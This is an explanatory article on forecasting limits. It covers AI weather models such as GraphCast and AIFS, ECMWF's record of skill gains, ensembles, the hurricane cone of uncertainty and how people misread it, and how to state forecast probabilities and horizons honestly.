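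The limit also applies only to single forecasts of the weather at a particular time, such as whether it will rain on a given afternoon. Forecasts of averages and slow, large-scale patterns can reach further, and so can probabilities from an ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting points. By 2013, according to ECMWF, its ensemble could predict the Madden–Julian oscillation, a belt of tropical rain that moves slowly eastward, about 27 days ahead. Forecasters can predict monthly average sea temperatures linked to El Niño several months ahead.

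### Starting points found with hindsight

*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) challenges the two-week limit using GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind. GraphCast learned from past weather instead of being given the equations of fluid flow. It uses the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago to predict the state six hours from now, and repeats this step to forecast further ahead.

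Vonich and Hakim searched for the starting points from which GraphCast would have predicted the weather of 2020 best. For each midnight and noon of that year, they did the following:

1. They ran GraphCast from the conditions in ERA5, a detailed reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model.
2. They measured how far the result differed from the weather that ERA5 shows for the following days.
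3. They calculated which small changes to the starting point would reduce that error, and made them.
4. They repeated this up to 100 times, first for a two-day window and then for longer ones, up to 14 days.

This produced 732 *hindcasts*, or forecasts of weather that has already happened. Their average squared error at ten days was 86% lower than when GraphCast started from ERA5 itself, and each improved by at least 77%. For 61 of the starting times, Vonich and Hakim extended the search to 32 days. In those hindcasts, the anomaly correlation stayed above 0.6 for 27.5 days. At day 15, they were about as accurate as ordinary GraphCast forecasts at day 5.

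Nobody could have issued these as forecasts, because finding the starting points required knowing the weather of the following weeks. Vonich and Hakim acknowledge this and claim only that such starting points exist.

Even that would be surprising if small-scale errors always ruin large-scale forecasts within two weeks. The version of GraphCast they used has a grid spacing of one degree, or about 110 km at the equator, so it leaves out thunderstorms and everything smaller. On the usual view, those omissions should have spoiled the hindcasts from any starting point. The search also couldn't fit the later weather freely, because it adjusted only two atmospheric states to match up to 128 later ones.

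But the new starting points may compensate for GraphCast's own faults instead of describing the atmosphere better. Similarly, a clock that loses ten minutes a day will show roughly the right time all day if someone sets it five minutes fast in the morning, which works better than setting it correctly even though the starting time is wrong.

Vonich and Hakim tested whether the starting points were simply more accurate by giving them to Pangu-Weather, an AI model with a different design. If so, they should have helped both models about equally. The starting points reduced Pangu-Weather's error most at day 4, by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast on the same day. Some Pangu-Weather forecasts became worse. The comparison is somewhat biased against the starting points, because Pangu-Weather accepts only one of the two states, doesn't use vertical wind and works on a finer grid. Vonich and Hakim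 conclude that the changes correct errors in both ERA5 and GraphCast.

Some of the corrections seem to fix real errors in ERA5. On average, the corrections strengthen the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics, and other evidence suggests that ERA5 makes this circulation too weak. But adding the average correction to every starting point reduced the error by only 1–2%. Nearly all the improvement came from changes specific to each date, which required hindsight.

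Chaos amplifies such changes. Small differences in GraphCast double about once a day, so they can grow about a millionfold in 20 days. Someone who knows the later weather can use this growth to steer the model towards it. Vonich and Hakim limited most of the searches to 14 days because longer ones required adjustments too fine for ordinary 32-bit numbers, which hold about seven digits. The 32-day searches used 64-bit numbers. If the extra weeks depend on digits that small, no weather instrument could measure them.

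The search may have found something like an adversarial example, a tiny change to an image that makes an AI mislabel it. Vonich and Hakim think this is unlikely because the improvements were so consistent and the average changes make physical sense. AI models can also reduce their squared error by predicting blurred maps with weak highs and lows, but Vonich and Hakim ruled this out because the hindcasts varied about as much as the real weather for most variables.

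### Do AI weather models have a butterfly effect?

The hindcasts are weaker evidence about the atmosphere if GraphCast lacks the process that is supposed to cause the limit. Palmer describes a 2023 test for this process by Tobias Selz and George Craig, who divided the usual initial errors by 1,000 and ran pairs of forecasts. The tiny differences grew very quickly at first in a physics-based model, as Lorenz's argument predicts, but not in Pangu-Weather. Vonich and Hakim found the same in GraphCast, where small differences shrank at first and then doubled about once a day.

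Newer models that produce ensembles don't clearly do better. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) compared four of them with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, using five-day forecasts from one date in June 2021. In all four, the errors gradually shifted to larger scales, as they should. But for features about 400 km across, three of the models started with errors that were already saturated, so the comparison could test rapid early growth only in the fourth, NeuralGCM. Its errors started less than a tenth as large, but they didn't grow as expected.

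*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes an explanation for the missing butterfly effect in AI models and for part of their accuracy. The models train on data that leave out small, fast motions. They can learn the average effect of those motions on large weather systems without reproducing them, so they don't inherit the rapid error growth.

They tested the idea on a simple system that Lorenz devised. Its 8 slow variables represent large-scale weather, and its 256 fast ones represent small-scale processes. They trained 12 neural networks of identical design on different amounts of detail. The networks trained only on the slow variables, at long intervals, forecast those variables well and showed no butterfly effect. The networks trained on all the variables, at short intervals, showed rapid error growth much like that of Lorenz's system,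 but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

Pangu-Weather showed a similar trade-off. It comes in separate versions that step forward 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. The 24-hour version had no butterfly effect and a horizon of 9.3 days. In the 1-hour version, small errors grew much as they do in a physics-based model, and the horizon fell to 2.0 days. Some of that loss may occur because the 1-hour version has to run 24 times as often, and each run adds its own error. Hassanzadeh and colleagues call this error growth "butterfly-like" because it differs from the real effect in some ways, such as not always beginning where it was raining.

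They also trained AI models to run the weather backwards. Physics-based models fail at this almost immediately because reversing friction and mixing makes small errors grow very quickly. An AI model trained on ERA5 stayed above the 0.6 threshold for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future. This suggests the atmosphere it learned is much smoother than the real one.

If GraphCast has learned a smoother atmosphere too, errors may grow more slowly in it than in the real one. Vonich and Hakim reply that they compared their hindcasts with the actual weather, not with other GraphCast runs. They suggest that small-scale errors may have only a weak effect on large weather systems, in which case the rapid growth missing from AI models matters less than most meteorologists think. Durran and Gingrich (2014) provide some independent support for this. They studied forecasts of two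 winter storms and found that the initial errors were largest at the longest wavelengths, so large-scale errors may often limit a forecast before small-scale ones have time to grow.

That finding concerns today's forecasts, which still have sizable large-scale errors. It doesn't show what would happen if those errors were nearly gone, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. Vonich and Hakim propose running their starting points in a physics-based model, which would show whether they still improve forecasts when small errors grow quickly. Using those starting points for real forecasts would also require a way to find them without knowing the later weather.

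## How weather forecasts gained extra days

Forecasters can't use hindsight to correct their starting points, so they have gained days more slowly, by measuring the present atmosphere better, improving their models and running many forecasts at once. ECMWF is a good case study because it has issued global forecasts since August 1979 and has measured their accuracy for decades.

### One day per decade

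*The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015) gives the usual rule of thumb that forecasts for 3 to 10 days ahead have gained about one day of range per decade. A six-day forecast in 2015 was therefore about as accurate as a five-day forecast in 2005.

The rule fits the early record well. Simmons and Hollingsworth (2001), in *Some aspects of the improvement in skill of numerical weather prediction*, found that ECMWF's forecasts for the northern hemisphere gained about a day between 1990 and 2001. The Irish Times' *Talking about the weather* describes a one-week forecast in 2020 as comparable to a three-day forecast in 1980, a gain of four days in four decades.

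Progress since 2000 may have been slower. A slide by ECMWF's former director-general Florence Rabier (Rabier, in *50 years of ECMWF*) equates a seven-day forecast in 2020 with a five-day forecast in 2000, but a history of data assimilation from ECMWF gives a smaller gain. It uses an anomaly correlation threshold of 0.85, much stricter than the usual 0.6. Northern hemisphere forecasts stayed above it for 5 days in 2002 and 6.3 days in 2022, a gain of 0.65 days per decade. The slide may use a different measure, or its two-day gain may just be rounded up.

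At the 0.6 threshold, the horizon is longer but less clear. Lynch writes in *Weather and climate forecasting* that ECMWF broke the "ten-day barrier" in February 2010. But the typical horizon of a single forecast is only eight or nine days, according to ECMWF's current user guide. Monthly scores vary a lot, so a record can come years before the average reaches the same level.

*Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025) found no clear recent improvement in the lead time at which the correlation falls below 0.80, partly because some years are easier to forecast than others. But the average error of six-day forecasts reached a record low, and over 20 years the share of five-day temperature forecasts with large errors (roughly, those off by more than 5°C) fell from about 7% to 3%.

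### Better starting points

More observations reduce the error in a forecast's starting point, especially where there were few before. The southern hemisphere is mostly ocean and has few weather stations. In the early 1980s, a three-day forecast there was only slightly better than a five-day forecast in the north. Satellites helped close most of that gap, and Simmons and Hollingsworth report that southern forecasts gained a full day in the three years before 2001.

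A gap in the observations can spoil the forecast for a distant region. Bauer and colleagues describe a six-day forecast for 15 February 2014 that was badly wrong over Europe. They traced much of the error to the tropical eastern Pacific, where there were few wind measurements. When they repeated the forecast but kept the simulated weather in that region close to what occurred, the error over Europe fell by about half.

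Observations alone can't supply a complete starting point for a forecast. In 2013, ECMWF was using 11–13 million observations twice a day to correct 80 million variables, and the rest of the information came from the previous forecast (Isaksen, 2013, *Data assimilation at ECMWF*). Combining the two sources is called *data assimilation*. It reduces the error in the starting point by giving more weight to whichever source is more reliable.

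Suppose the previous forecast gives a temperature of 10°C with a typical error of 1°C, and a thermometer reads 12°C with a typical error of 2°C. If the errors are independent, the best average weights each source by one over its squared error, so the forecast counts four times as much as the thermometer. The combined estimate is 10.4°C, with a typical error of 0.9°C, which is smaller than either source's.

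ECMWF's method since 1997, *4D-Var*, does this for the whole atmosphere over a period of several hours, now usually 12. For a single variable, it looks for the starting value $x$ that minimizes

$$J(x) = \frac{(x - x_b)^2}{\sigma_b^2} + \sum_i \frac{(y_i - h_i(x))^2}{\sigma_i^2}.$$

Here $x_b$ is the value from the previous forecast, $y_i$ is an observation, and $h_i(x)$ is the model's prediction of that observation when it starts from $x$. Each $\sigma$ is a typical error. The first term penalizes departures from the previous forecast, and the second penalizes departures from the observations.

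The earlier method treated all observations in the period as if they came from the same moment. With 4D-Var, a satellite reading from 3 p.m. can correct the estimate for 9 a.m., because the model connects the two times.

In the four years after ECMWF introduced 4D-Var, along with other upgrades, the typical error of its one-day forecasts of the 500-hectopascal height fell from 13.4 to 9.1 meters in the northern hemisphere and from 19.7 to 10.7 meters in the southern. To check whether the weather had become easier to forecast, Simmons and Hollingsworth added up the improvements that ECMWF had measured when testing each upgrade before release. The total matched the actual improvement almost exactly.

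ECMWF estimates how much observations contribute from forecasts made with the system behind ERA5, its reconstruction of past weather. That system never changes, so its forecasts improve mainly because the observations do. Their horizon at the 0.85 threshold grew from 5.5 days in 2002 to 5.9 days in 2022, or 0.2 days per decade. That leaves about 0.45 of the 0.65 days gained per decade to be explained by better models and data assimilation.

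The split is only approximate, because an observation's value depends on the method that uses it. Until the mid-1990s, satellite measurements of temperature and humidity had at best a neutral effect on forecasts at most centers. Satellite data became valuable once newer methods could use the raw readings directly.

### Finer models and more computing

Even with a perfect starting point, a forecast would have errors if the model were wrong. A weather model divides the atmosphere into cells and uses approximate formulas for anything smaller than a cell, such as a thundercloud. A finer grid reduces this error because the model can calculate more of these processes directly, and research improves the formulas for the rest. According to ECMWF's history of its models, the 1979 version had 48 lines of latitude, compared with 2,560 today.

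Computing power reduces errors indirectly, by allowing finer grids, more thorough data assimilation and more forecasts. Halving the distance between grid points requires four times as many points across the globe and time steps about half as long, so it takes roughly eight times as much computing. Since 2023, ECMWF has also produced daily forecasts on a 4.4 km grid, about half the spacing of its main 9 km model. Haiden and colleagues report that the 4.4 km forecasts have errors a few percent smaller for temperature and wind near the ground.

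A better model can also make errors grow faster. Simmons and Hollingsworth recall that between 1981 and 1994, ECMWF's forecasts for a few days ahead became much more accurate, but the model also came to amplify small errors faster. Longer forecasts therefore improved less than expected. The older model had probably been too sluggish, so the faster growth was more realistic.

Even so, better models seem to have contributed most. Källén and Magnusson (2013), in *Factors influencing skill improvements in the ECMWF forecasting system*, attributed most of the improvement over 30 years to the model, with a large contribution from better starting points around 2000 and a smaller one from additional observations. Their comparison covers only the middle of the atmosphere outside the tropics, and only the satellite era, so it leaves out the benefit of having satellites at all.

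### Running many forecasts

An ensemble doesn't make the starting point or the model more accurate. It shows how much their errors matter on a particular day. ECMWF's works like this:

1. Data assimilation gives a best estimate of the current weather. ECMWF makes 50 slightly different versions of it, all plausible given the uncertainty.
2. It runs the model from each version. It also varies the approximate formulas a little, because the model is uncertain too.
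3. Forecasters count the results. If 20 of the 50 runs have rain in Paris on Saturday, the chance of rain is 40%.
4. Over many forecasts, ECMWF compares the *spread*, which is the standard deviation of the runs, with the actual error of their average. The two should be equal. If the spread is too small, the forecasts are overconfident.

Haiden and colleagues found that in the winter of 2024–25, the spread of the forecasts matched their error very well for the 500-hectopascal height but was too small for temperatures about 1.5 km above sea level. An upgrade in November 2024 increased the spread near the ground so much that some runs showed rather extreme weather, and ECMWF planned to reduce the spread again.

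An ensemble's spread should match its error on average, and it should also be larger on days when the error is larger. The spread of ECMWF's ensemble follows these daily changes only moderately well one day ahead but generally well six days ahead. At six days, forecasters can therefore use it to identify situations that are unusually hard to predict.

Forecasters can also average the runs into one forecast, the *ensemble mean*, which stays useful for longer than any single run. Suppose a storm ten days from now is equally likely to pass north or south of a town, and half of the runs show each outcome. The town will be 8°C warmer than average if the storm passes to the north and 4°C colder than average if it passes to the south.

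| Forecast | Error if 8°C warmer | Error if 4°C colder | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A run with the storm to the north (+8°C) | 0 | 12 | 72 |
| A run with the storm to the south (−4°C) | 12 | 0 | 72 |
| Ensemble mean (+2°C) | 6 | 6 | 36 |
| Climate average (0°C) | 8 | 4 | 40 |

Each run does much worse than the climate average because it predicts only one storm track, which is wrong half the time. The ensemble mean does slightly better than the climate average.

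More generally, if the runs differ from the real weather about as much as they differ from each other, averaging many of them halves the squared error, from $2\sigma^2(1 - \text{ACC})$ to $\sigma^2(1 - \text{ACC})$, where ACC is the correlation of a single run. The ensemble mean therefore beats the climate average until that correlation reaches zero, whereas a single run does so only until 0.5. The mean's own correlation is about $\sqrt{\text{ACC}}$, so it can still be 0.6 when the individual runs have fallen to 0.36.

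According to ECMWF's user guide, in the year to June 2024 the ensemble mean was as good on day 9 as an individual run was on day 7. The ensemble mean's correlation typically falls to 0.6 around day 10.

Averaging the runs removes detail. In the example, the town will never be 2°C warmer than average, and no run predicts that it will be. If 50 runs put a storm in 50 slightly different places, the mean shows a broad, weak area of low pressure instead of a storm. Someone worried about extreme weather has to look at the individual runs. According to an anniversary book from ECMWF (2025), the ensemble showed a significant probability of a severe windstorm in the northeastern United States 9.5 days before Hurricane Sandy reached New Jersey in 2012, which was two days before Sandy formed.

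### What AI ensembles have added

ECMWF now runs AI models alongside its physics-based ones. The single-forecast version of its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) became operational in February 2025, and an ensemble version, AIFS ENS, followed on 1 July 2025. The ensemble version produces 51 forecasts up to 15 days ahead on a 31 km grid.

An AI model trained to minimize squared error learns to produce something like the ensemble mean, with its weak highs and lows. ECMWF's *Newsletter No. 185* (2025) explains that AIFS ENS instead trains directly on a probabilistic score. The usual one is the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS), which extends the idea of the Brier score to quantities such as temperature:

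$$\text{CRPS} = \text{average of } |x - y| \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{average of } |x - x'|.$$

Here $y$ is the actual value, and $x$ and $x'$ are values drawn independently from the forecast. The first part measures how far the forecasts miss, and the second lowers the score when the forecasts are spread out. A lower score is better. For the town in the example, a single run and the ensemble mean both score 6°C on average. The full ensemble, with half its runs at +8°C and half at −4°C, scores 3°C. Training a model on this score therefore favors forecasts that show both storm tracks over ones that blur them together.

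Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that AI forecasts typically have errors 5–15% smaller than physics-based ones in the medium range, up to about two weeks ahead. For rain, the improvement is about 10%, which is equivalent to half a day to a day of extra lead time. For the 500-hectopascal height, Haiden and colleagues put the single AI forecast about a third of a day ahead of the physics-based one. That is almost as much as ECMWF gained in a decade from better physics-based models and data assimilation.

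The AI models still depend on the older system. They learn from ERA5 and start from the conditions that ECMWF's data assimilation produces. Their lead tends to shrink unless ECMWF retrains them on more recent weather. They predict the tracks of tropical cyclones better than the physics-based model, but they underestimate the storms' strength.

They can also fail in ways that a physics-based model would not. Slides from ECMWF (2026) show the single-forecast version producing blobs of rain far from any real weather system, which staff called "Rain Pox". The model had learned that wet soil goes with rain and treated the soil as a cause of the rain. It began forecasting these false patches of rain when an upgrade to the physics-based system changed the soil moisture values it received. ECMWF corrected the values and retrained the model to rely less on soil moisture, which also slightly improved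 its scores.

ECMWF replaced AIFS ENS with a second version on 12 May 2026. The figures above are for the first.

### Asking a coarser question

Forecasters can predict more than about two weeks ahead if they predict in less detail. Bauer and colleagues put the forecasting limit at hours to days for small-scale events, one to two weeks for severe weather, about a month for large-scale weather patterns and about a season for unusual conditions in the global circulation.

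Averaging helps because day-to-day variations in the weather partly cancel out, while slower influences remain. Suppose a warm ocean raises a region's temperature by 1°C every day, and daily temperatures typically vary around that by 4°C. Any particular day then has only about a 60% chance of being warmer than average. If the days were independent, the weekly average would vary by just 1.5°C, and a week would have about a 75% chance of being warmer than average. In reality, a warm day often follows another warm day, so averaging helps less than this.

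*ECMWF forecast performance* (Haiden, 2024) compares forecasts for individual weeks of 2003–2016, using a skill score based on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). The skill fell from about 0.5 for days 5–11 to 0.2 for days 12–18. A skill of 0.2 is modest, but the middle of that second period is 15 days ahead.

The evidence of improvement is weaker for weeks three and four. Haiden and colleagues tested ECMWF's forecasts of unusually cold winter weather 19–32 days ahead against the assumption that the conditions forecast for week two would persist. The forecasts have recently started to beat that baseline by a wide margin, but much of the change came from the baseline getting worse, because recent winters had few long-lasting weather patterns. The committee that advises ECMWF's member states saw no statistically robust increase in skill at this range.

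Seasonal forecasts rely on parts of the climate that change slowly, especially the ocean. During an El Niño, the surface of the tropical Pacific is unusually warm for months, which shifts rainfall and winds around the world. During a La Niña, it is unusually cool. Seasonal models simulate the ocean and atmosphere together, typically one to six months ahead. In 2024, ECMWF's model correctly predicted a change from El Niño to La Niña, although its early forecasts showed the Pacific cooling faster than it did.

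La Niña tends to bring more Atlantic hurricanes. On 1 May 2024, the model predicted 23 tropical storms in the Atlantic that season, give or take 4, compared with an average of about 13. There were 18. The model correctly predicted a busier season than usual, but its count was too high by 5, about as far off as the average was. It also predicted that the storms' total energy would be about 100% above average, but the actual figure was 20% above. One season is too little evidence to judge the model's overall skill.

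How far ahead a seasonal forecast can reach also depends on when it starts. In the winter of 2024–25, the Pacific was too close to normal to have much influence, and ECMWF's temperature forecast missed the pattern of warm and cold areas over North America. Forecasters can see the state of the Pacific before they issue a forecast, so they know that such a season will be harder to predict.

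## The hurricane cone and other ways of stating uncertainty

Forecasters have to explain how uncertain a prediction is to people who may need to leave their homes. The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) has done this since 2002 with its *forecast cone*, a shape on a map that starts at a storm's current position and widens along the predicted path. The cone accounted for more than 70% of page views on the NHC's website in the five days when Hurricane Irma approached Miami in 2017, according to *Check out the brand-new hurricane 'cone of uncertainty' graphics arriving this season* (Henson, 2026).

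### How NHC draws the cone

NHC predicts where the center of a storm will be at eight times over the next five days. The National Hurricane Center's *Definition of the NHC Track Forecast Cone* explains how it turns those points into a cone:

1. For each lead time, NHC collects the errors of its official forecasts from the previous five years. An error is the distance between where it expected the center to be and where the center was at that time.
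2. It finds the distance that two-thirds of those errors fall within.
3. It draws a circle with that radius around each predicted position.
4. It encloses the area that the circles sweep out along the path, and leaves the circles themselves off the map.

These are the radii for the 2026 season, based on errors from 2021–2025:

| Lead time | Atlantic | Eastern and central Pacific |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 46 km | 46 km |
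| 24 hours | 72 km | 69 km |
| 36 hours | 91 km | 89 km |
| 48 hours | 115 km | 104 km |
| 60 hours | 143 km | 122 km |
| 72 hours | 176 km | 144 km |
| 96 hours | 248 km | 196 km |
| 120 hours | 370 km | 256 km |

The Atlantic circle for a five-day forecast is 740 km across. At most lead times, the circles are 4–8% smaller than in 2025 because NHC's forecasts have improved. Being just outside the cone is no safer than before, because NHC still sets each circle's radius so that a third of storm centers will fall outside it.

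The two-thirds figure applies to each circle, not to the whole path. A storm that follows the predicted path half a day late may be outside the circle for a given time but still inside the cone.

The cone's width depends only on the ocean basin and the lead time, so every Atlantic storm in a season gets the same size circle at each lead time. In early October 2016, Hurricanes Matthew and Nicole were both in the Atlantic. Nicole was much harder to forecast, but the width of the cones didn't show this.

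The cone can therefore be calibrated over a season and still mislead people about a particular storm. Suppose half the storms are easy to forecast and stay within a given circle 80% of the time, while the other half are hard to forecast and stay within it 53% of the time. The average is about two-thirds, as intended, but the circle is too wide for the easy storms and too narrow for the hard ones.

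In *Predicting Tropical Cyclone Track Forecast Errors using a Probabilistic Neural Network*, Fernandez, Barnes and colleagues (2025) trained small neural networks on National Hurricane Center forecasts from 2013–2023 to predict an ellipse for each forecast as an alternative to the cone. The networks use information such as the storm's strength and how far apart four weather models placed it, and the ellipse can be longer in the direction where the error is likely to be larger. In tests on years left out of the training, ellipses meant to contain 66% of storm centers contained very nearly that share. The ellipses also had a better continuous ranked probability score than the cone for most forecasts. For Atlantic storms at landfall, the cone's average score was about twice as bad.

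An ensemble did about as well as the networks, but NHC can't simply publish one next to its own forecast, because the two maps could contradict each other. Fernandez and colleagues give the example of an official track that reaches land at Miami when most of the ensemble's runs go further north. NHC eventually wants a cone that adapts more to the individual storm, according to Smith (2026), in *National Hurricane Center updates forecast products ahead of 2026 season*.

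### Mistaking the cone for the storm, or for a safe border

Hurricane Charley drew attention to the cone's problems in August 2004. For more than a day, the cone's center line ran over Tampa Bay. But Charley came ashore at Punta Gorda, about 70 miles to the south, less than two hours after NHC moved the line. Punta Gorda's county had been inside the cone for four days, and NHC's director said nobody there should have been surprised.

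Many people had not evacuated when Hurricane Charley struck Florida's southwest coast. In areas at risk from even a category 1 hurricane, the weakest kind, 31% of people on that coast evacuated, compared with 53% around Tampa Bay, according to a government survey cited in *Misinterpretations of the "Cone of Uncertainty" in Florida* (Broad, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2007). About half of those who stayed on the southwest coast said they would have left if Charley had seemed likely to hit them directly. In every area studied, 57–68% called the cone graphic very important to their decision. Broad and colleagues caution that these results don't prove the graphic kept people at home, since evacuation also depends on things like transport, pets and official orders.

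Larger surveys have since asked people what they think the cone means. Evans, Broad and colleagues (2021), in *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Evaluate Public Comprehension of the "Cone of Uncertainty" Graphic*, surveyed 2,847 Florida residents online in 2019. They found that:

- 44% thought the graphic showed the storm's size.
- 48% thought it meant that areas outside the cone were not predicted to be damaged.
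- 48% thought the cone contained every possible path of the storm's center.

These were true-or-false questions, so people who guessed would have been wrong about half the time. The results show that many people don't know what the cone means, but not that nearly half of respondents firmly believe it marks a safe border. Some respondents may also have answered carelessly or misunderstood the scale, since 29% said a hurricane warning would worry them least of the alerts on the map. The sample was younger and better educated than Florida's population.

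Experiments give better evidence that the drawing itself causes some of the confusion. Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr (2017), in *Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data*, randomly assigned 179 students in Utah to see either a cone or a set of lines showing possible tracks. Of those who saw the cone, 70% said it showed the hurricane getting larger over time, compared with 39% of those who saw the lines. The difference was 0.66 standard deviations, usually considered a medium-sized effect. Only 39% of the cone group said the display showed forecasters becoming less certain about the path, which is what the cone's widening means, compared with 53% of the group that saw lines.

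Drawing the tracks creates a different problem. In a second experiment, 43 students saw two oil rigs on a map of possible tracks and chose which would suffer more damage. The rig nearer the middle of the tracks was always the better answer. Students chose the farther rig in 12 of 688 trials when no track touched it, but in 304 of 688 when one did. They treated a track as a route the storm was likely to take, although it was only one sample from many possible routes.

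In *Dynamic Ensemble Visualizations to Support Understanding for Uncertain Trajectories*, Witt and Clegg (2021) replaced the lines with small squares that move along the possible paths. Students used either this display or the cone to decide whether to evacuate a town. With either display, they evacuated about 95% of towns well inside the cone's boundary. Beyond the boundary, they evacuated 8% of towns with the cone and 39% with the moving squares, even though the instructions for the cone explained that it contained only 67% of the predicted paths.

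The difference is large, but the analysis included only eight people, all students in Colorado. It also doesn't show that the moving squares led to better decisions. Participants were told that both unnecessary and missed evacuations were costly, but not how costly, so there was no correct evacuation rate. In a later experiment, still lines produced similar evacuation rates, so showing many paths seems to matter more than making them move.

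### What NHC has changed

After Charley, NHC's parent agency, the National Weather Service, asked the public to choose between the existing cone and two versions without the central line. Of the 962 people who responded, 540 preferred the existing cone. The respondents were volunteers who already followed NHC's work, and people may not prefer the version they understand best. NHC now publishes the cone both with and without the line.

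In 2007, the National Hurricane Center also changed how it sets the cone's width. According to an update from the center, it originally sized the circles using the average error over ten years, then switched to the two-thirds rule over five years. A five-year record contains fewer storms, but it better reflects how accurate the forecasts are now.

The 2026 cone also shows hurricane and tropical storm warnings for inland areas, while earlier versions showed them only for the coast. It uses one shade for all five days. The old version had a dotted area for the last two days, and 58% of respondents in the Florida survey thought this area showed the storm at its largest.

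During the 2026 season, NHC tested an experimental cone alongside the standard one. It uses ellipses instead of circles, and NHC expects each ellipse to contain the storm's center 90% of the time. The National Weather Service invited comments on the experimental cone until 30 November (*Soliciting Comments on the Experimental Tropical Cyclone Track and Error Cone Graphics*, 2026).

Enlarging the circles would have put many more people inside a cone year after year, often without any damage, and they might have stopped paying attention. Ellipses avoid much of this because most of the error four or five days ahead is in the storm's speed, not its direction. Robbie Berg of NHC told Henson that going to 90% therefore makes the cone longer but not much wider.

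People may still assume they are safe outside the experimental cone, but the storm's center would leave it one time in ten instead of one in three. It is still based on past forecast errors, so it doesn't show which storms are unusually hard to predict.

Neither version shows where the damage will be. In 2022, Hurricane Ian came ashore near the right-hand edge of its cone, and its storm surge flooded Naples, which was outside the cone. People in Naples needed to know the chance of flooding or dangerous wind there, whatever path the center took. NHC has published the chance of strong winds at particular places since 2006, and some of the journalists interviewed for *How Data Journalists Visualize Uncertainty* (2026) suggested showing such probabilities as colors on a map. NHC also has a map of how far a storm's winds currently extend, but in *Soliciting Public Comments through September 7,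 2026* (2026), the National Weather Service proposed ending it after the 2026 season.

### What "a 30% chance of rain" refers to

People often misunderstand the chance of rain given in a forecast. In the United States, it is normally the probability that at least 0.01 inch of rain (about a quarter of a millimeter) will fall at any given point in the forecast area during a stated period, often 12 hours.

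Very different situations can produce the same chance of rain. If a forecaster is certain that scattered showers will wet 30% of a county, each point in it has a 30% chance of rain. If the forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance of a storm that soaks the whole county, the chance at each point is also 30%. The percentage also doesn't measure how long or how hard it will rain.

In a survey published in 2005, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues asked pedestrians in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York what "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" means. New York was the only city where most people chose the standard meaning, that it rains on three out of ten days with such a forecast. People in the European cities tended to think that it would rain for 30% of the day or over 30% of the area.

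Those people may have understood percentages but had to guess what this one referred to, because the forecast left it out. A clearer version would be "On 3 out of 10 days with this forecast, at least 0.01 inch of rain falls where you are."

### From daily temperatures to odds

As skill runs out, forecasters can change the question instead of attaching ever more uncertainty to the same one. US government forecasts for temperature do this in stages:

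| Period | What the forecast gives | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| The next 7 days | A high and a low for each day | The average for the date |
| Days 8–14 | The odds that the week as a whole will be below, near or above normal | 33% each |
| Weeks 3 and 4 | The odds that the two weeks together will be below or above normal | 50% each |
| The next three months | The odds that the season will be below, near or above normal | 33% each |

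The three categories come from 30 years of records, divided so that each contains a third of past periods. Where forecasters have no reason to favor any category in a seasonal outlook, they mark the area "equal chances", which means the forecast there is no better than the baseline.

A small shift in the odds carries little information. Suppose a seasonal outlook gives a 40% chance of above-normal temperatures, 33% of near-normal and 27% of below-normal, and these odds are perfectly calibrated. Its Brier skill over equal odds is only about 0.01. With odds of 60%, 33% and 7%, the skill would be 0.21. The map shows both forecasts in colors for "above normal", with a darker shade for the higher probability. Readers could easily mistake the darker shade for hotter weather, much as people take a wider cone to mean a bigger storm.

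Changing the question also makes the answer less useful for some purposes. Knowing that a warm season is slightly more likely than usual may help a farmer decide how much water to store, but it is little help to a couple planning an outdoor wedding.

### Do numbers improve decisions?

A percentage is useful when people should act on a risk even though the bad outcome is unlikely. Suppose salting a town's roads costs $1,000, and leaving them unsalted on a freezing night costs $6,000. The town should salt whenever the chance of freezing is above one in six. A forecast low of 1°C suggests that salting is unnecessary, but the chance of freezing might still be 30%. Not salting would then cost $1,800 on average.

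In three experiments published in 2012, Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc asked volunteers to play the manager of a road maintenance company and decide whether to salt the roads. All the volunteers received temperature forecasts, and some also received the probability of freezing. Those who saw the probabilities trusted the forecasts more and made better decisions overall, salting more often when it was worthwhile and less often when it wasn't. Advice on whether to salt didn't improve decisions on its own, but advice combined with probabilities worked best.

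In five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) found that mentioning uncertainty reduced trust only slightly, and mostly when the researchers described it in words instead of numbers. The result is relevant to forecasters, who sometimes worry that the public will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. But the experiments were about facts such as migration figures, not forecasts. Trust in a forecaster may depend more on how often people see the forecasts fail.

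### Writing an honest horizon statement

A forecast is easier to use and to check if it states how far ahead it has any skill. Such a *horizon statement* needs five parts:

- **Target:** exactly what the forecast is about. Much of the confusion over the cone comes from people expecting it to show damage, when it shows only where the storm's center may go.
- **Lead time:** how far ahead each probability applies.
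- **Probability:** a number for each possible result, including "something else" if the list may be incomplete.
- **Past hit rate:** how often events given a similar probability happened, and in how many cases.
- **Cutoff:** the point beyond which the forecaster offers only the baseline, as with "equal chances".

Here is one for a chess engine playing White in the position from Deep Blue's game against Kasparov. The numbers are invented.

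> With three minutes per move, Stockfish 16 has a 45% chance of playing the pawn capture axb5 next in this position, a 25% chance of the queen move Qb6, a 15% chance of the bishop move Be4 and a 15% chance of something else. In 120 earlier positions where the same forecaster gave a move about 45%, the engine played it 53 times. The forecaster's Brier skill score, measured against equal odds on every legal move, has averaged 0.30 for the engine's next move and 0.08 for the one after that. It has been below 0.05 from the third move onward, so the forecast for those moves gives every legal move equal odds. The engine has a 95% chance of winning the game against this opponent. In 200 earlier games with a similar rating difference, the stronger side won 188.

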